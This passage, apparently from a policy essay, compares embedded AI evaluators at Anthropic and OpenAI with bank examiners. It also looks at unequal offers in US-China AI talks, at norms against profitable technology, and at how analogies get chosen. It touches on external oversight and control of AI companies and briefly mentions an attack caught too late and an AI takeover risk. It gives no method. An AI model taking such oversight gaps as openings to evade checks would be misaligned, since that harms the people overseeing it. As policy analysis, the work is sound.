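One possible reason is regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. In 1934 a senator wanted to bar bank examiners from taking jobs at banks, and an examiner objected that examiners had nothing else to look forward to. The problem persists, and in 2020 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had 11 ways of reducing the risk, such as rotating its lead examiners.

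An FDIC official replied that neither agency had found any evidence of capture in a four-year review, according to FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs*. That is only mildly reassuring, since a captured examiner's files might describe a healthy bank. The study comparing state and federal examiners is more informative. It eventually attributed the states' leniency mainly to concern for local economies and, to some extent, to smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were hoping for jobs at banks.

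The clearest failures came after supervisors had found the problem. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Finding problems is therefore not enough unless someone also makes the bank fix them.

| Condition | American bank examiners | AI evaluators in late 2026 |
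|---|---|---|
| Enough staff | Hundreds at the largest banks | Six from METR at Anthropic, and small teams at OpenAI |
| Access | A legal right to see records and question staff | Employee-like at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI |
| Known signs of trouble | Bad loans and thin capital, with thousands of past failures to study | Few agreed measures and only a few serious incidents |
| Power to force changes | Regulators can fine a bank, restrict its dividends or remove its managers | None, apart from publishing what they find |
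| Security of position | The bank can't send them away | The company can end the arrangement |

The case for placing evaluators inside companies is at least as strong for AI as for banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. They could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Anna August's *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own teams saw warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company knew. August, who audits AI systems for a living, wants the law to require audits that cover the systems companies use for testing.

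OpenAI has been less open than Anthropic. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four groups OpenAI chose can read the company's internal messages. Only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo, one of the four, can speak freely only with approved staff, and has to involve OpenAI before a serious conversation with anyone else. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask it to approve more people, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

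In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but says it has not met Altman's commitment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work at OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain what limits they worked under. That right is valuable because it lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete inspection.

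Money is a smaller problem than it looks. In 2020 the FDIC budgeted $1.06 billion to supervise about 3,300 institutions, or roughly $320,000 each. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. However, most of the banks the FDIC supervises are small, and METR also has to pay for other research. METR would also struggle to hire hundreds of qualified people, however much it paid.

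The source of the money is a bigger concern. Gyges points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. METR also received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Banks also fund their regulators, but they have to pay their fees no matter what the examiners find.

Political trust is another difficulty. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, similar to those bank regulators use against regulatory capture.

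The missing condition is the power to enforce rules. On September 29, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to independent outside auditing. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that nobody can enforce it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would come much closer to bank supervision. Government agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each requires, and examiners inside the companies would check compliance. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

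Evaluators inside AI companies will very probably find things that outsiders would miss, but the companies are much less certain to act on those findings. Publication puts some pressure on them, since METR's November report on Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation. Still, the banking record suggests that even examiners with legal powers sometimes fail to use them in time.

### Offers that keep one side ahead

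The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have preserved America's nuclear lead. A country that is behind has reason to refuse a deal like this, because it can still catch up if it refuses, while accepting would keep it behind. This applies only if the country thinks it can catch up, fears what the leader might do with its advantage, and is offered nothing to make up for staying behind.

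Countries have sometimes accepted unequal terms when those conditions were absent. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of Britain's or the United States'. Japan was unlikely to win a shipbuilding race, and the other two promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The agreement held until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Most countries also accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep the bomb, but many of them didn't want one or had American protection. The evidence from 1946 is weaker than it looks, because Stalin might have refused a fair offer too.

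American companies build the most capable AI models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. China has reason to think it can close the gap. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive even with far less computing power, which American export controls have restricted. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends those controls to data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the United States proposed freezing AI at its present level while keeping these controls, China would have much the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had.

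One response is that the United States may not need China's agreement. The newsletter *America First* argues that if no other country can produce a frontier model, the United States could slow down by itself. But that works only while the United States keeps its lead, and a lead of a few months would allow only a short slowdown.

The talks of autumn 2026 have avoided this problem so far by leaving capabilities alone. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to use the meeting to gain more time for controlling AI. Axios reported that the summit led to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must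 always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

None of these steps would change which country is ahead, so they fit the lesson. But they support it only weakly, because governments tend to start with easy steps anyway. A proposal from either side to limit training would be a harder test.

More balanced offers are possible. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured one of the other side's underground nuclear explosions to find out whether they could agree on its size. Both countries had the same access, so neither gave up more than the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that this experiment helped later arms control, and suggests that rivals could now work together on ways to verify AI agreements. An exchange on AI safety could be similarly balanced,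 because China has something to offer. The Carnegie Endowment says China's AI regulations are the most detailed in the world and include compulsory registration and testing of models.

An essay in Lawfare argues for a bolder option, a joint US-China AI laboratory. This would remove the problem of one country having a lead, but it would require much more trust. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding which found that countries could share complex nuclear safety technology only by cooperating closely, because each side risked revealing secrets. China will probably refuse a deal that keeps it behind and offers nothing in return, but there is little evidence that it would accept an equal one.

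### Norms against a profitable technology

Norms work because scientists who violate them can lose their colleagues' respect, companies can lose customers or permits, and politicians can lose votes. Norms worked most easily against geoengineering, which had few researchers and little profit at stake. But the cases of nuclear reactors in Germany and genetically modified crops show that norms can also defeat a large private interest, at least in one region.

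Most of the helpful conditions are missing for AI. Companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year by selling access to their models. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, while researchers submitted more than 21,000 papers to a single AI conference, NeurIPS, in 2025. Unlike a challenge trial, a training run doesn't need an ethics board's approval. Europeans could keep modified crops out of their own fields whatever American farmers did, but a country that refuses to build dangerous AI could still be attacked with someone else's.

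Moral doubts did not stop physicists in the Manhattan Project from building the atomic bomb. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) examines why they kept working on a weapon they knew could be catastrophic, and finds reasons much like those AI developers give today. Many joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligent AI is possible, someone will very probably build it. One wartime project, chosen because the scientists succeeded, is too little evidence for such a strong conclusion.

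A norm would also not need every AI researcher's agreement. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and many of their employees signed the July statement on pacing. Outside pressure is also growing. August mentions a call from the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel Prize winners for a global slowdown, and a warning from over 3,000 economists, but thinks stopping first would be too risky for any company or country. That is probably right about a long halt, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both managed short ones.

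Norms alone are therefore unlikely to stop frontier AI. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because profits, the number of developers and national borders all work against them. Norms may do more against specific practices, such as training a model while a known security flaw remains unfixed. A company loses little by giving up a practice like that, and its own staff can notice if it doesn't.

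### How a preferred conclusion shapes the analogy

People often choose an analogy because it supports what they already believe. The Manhattan Project has served at least three arguments:

| Who used it | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| A commission that advises Congress on China, in 2024 | The United States should start a similar programme to race to advanced AI |
| The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) | The real lesson is to invest in talent and steady research funding, as China is doing |
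| An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site | A second such project could end in disaster, so countries should stop trying to outpace their rivals |

All three arguments are based on facts about the project, but each includes only the facts that support it. The project produced a bomb quickly, depended on talented scientists and public money, and continued after the German threat had faded.

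The choice of comparison can also decide which dangers seem important. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, prefers nuclear winter to nuclear war as an analogy. It focuses mainly on disruption that spreads through society, such as disinformation, and the effects of a nuclear winter would also spread in complicated ways. Someone worried about a sudden AI takeover would find the comparison much less natural.

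Money and status can influence the choice too. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, describes Cold War experts who advised the government and publicly argued for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. Their conclusions could still have been right, but people who relied on their advice needed to know about that work. The same applies when the head of an AI company compares the evaluators it has chosen to bank supervisors, or when a bank lobby describes how many examiners its members have to deal with.

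The test for transfer doesn't remove this bias, because someone can leave an inconvenient condition off the list. One safeguard is to apply the test to the comparison an opponent would choose. A critic of embedded evaluators might compare them to credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The companies selling those securities chose the agencies and paid them. METR takes no cash from the companies it evaluates, so one of the incentives behind those ratings is weaker. But AI companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, which makes METR closer to a rating agency than to a bank examiner in that respect.
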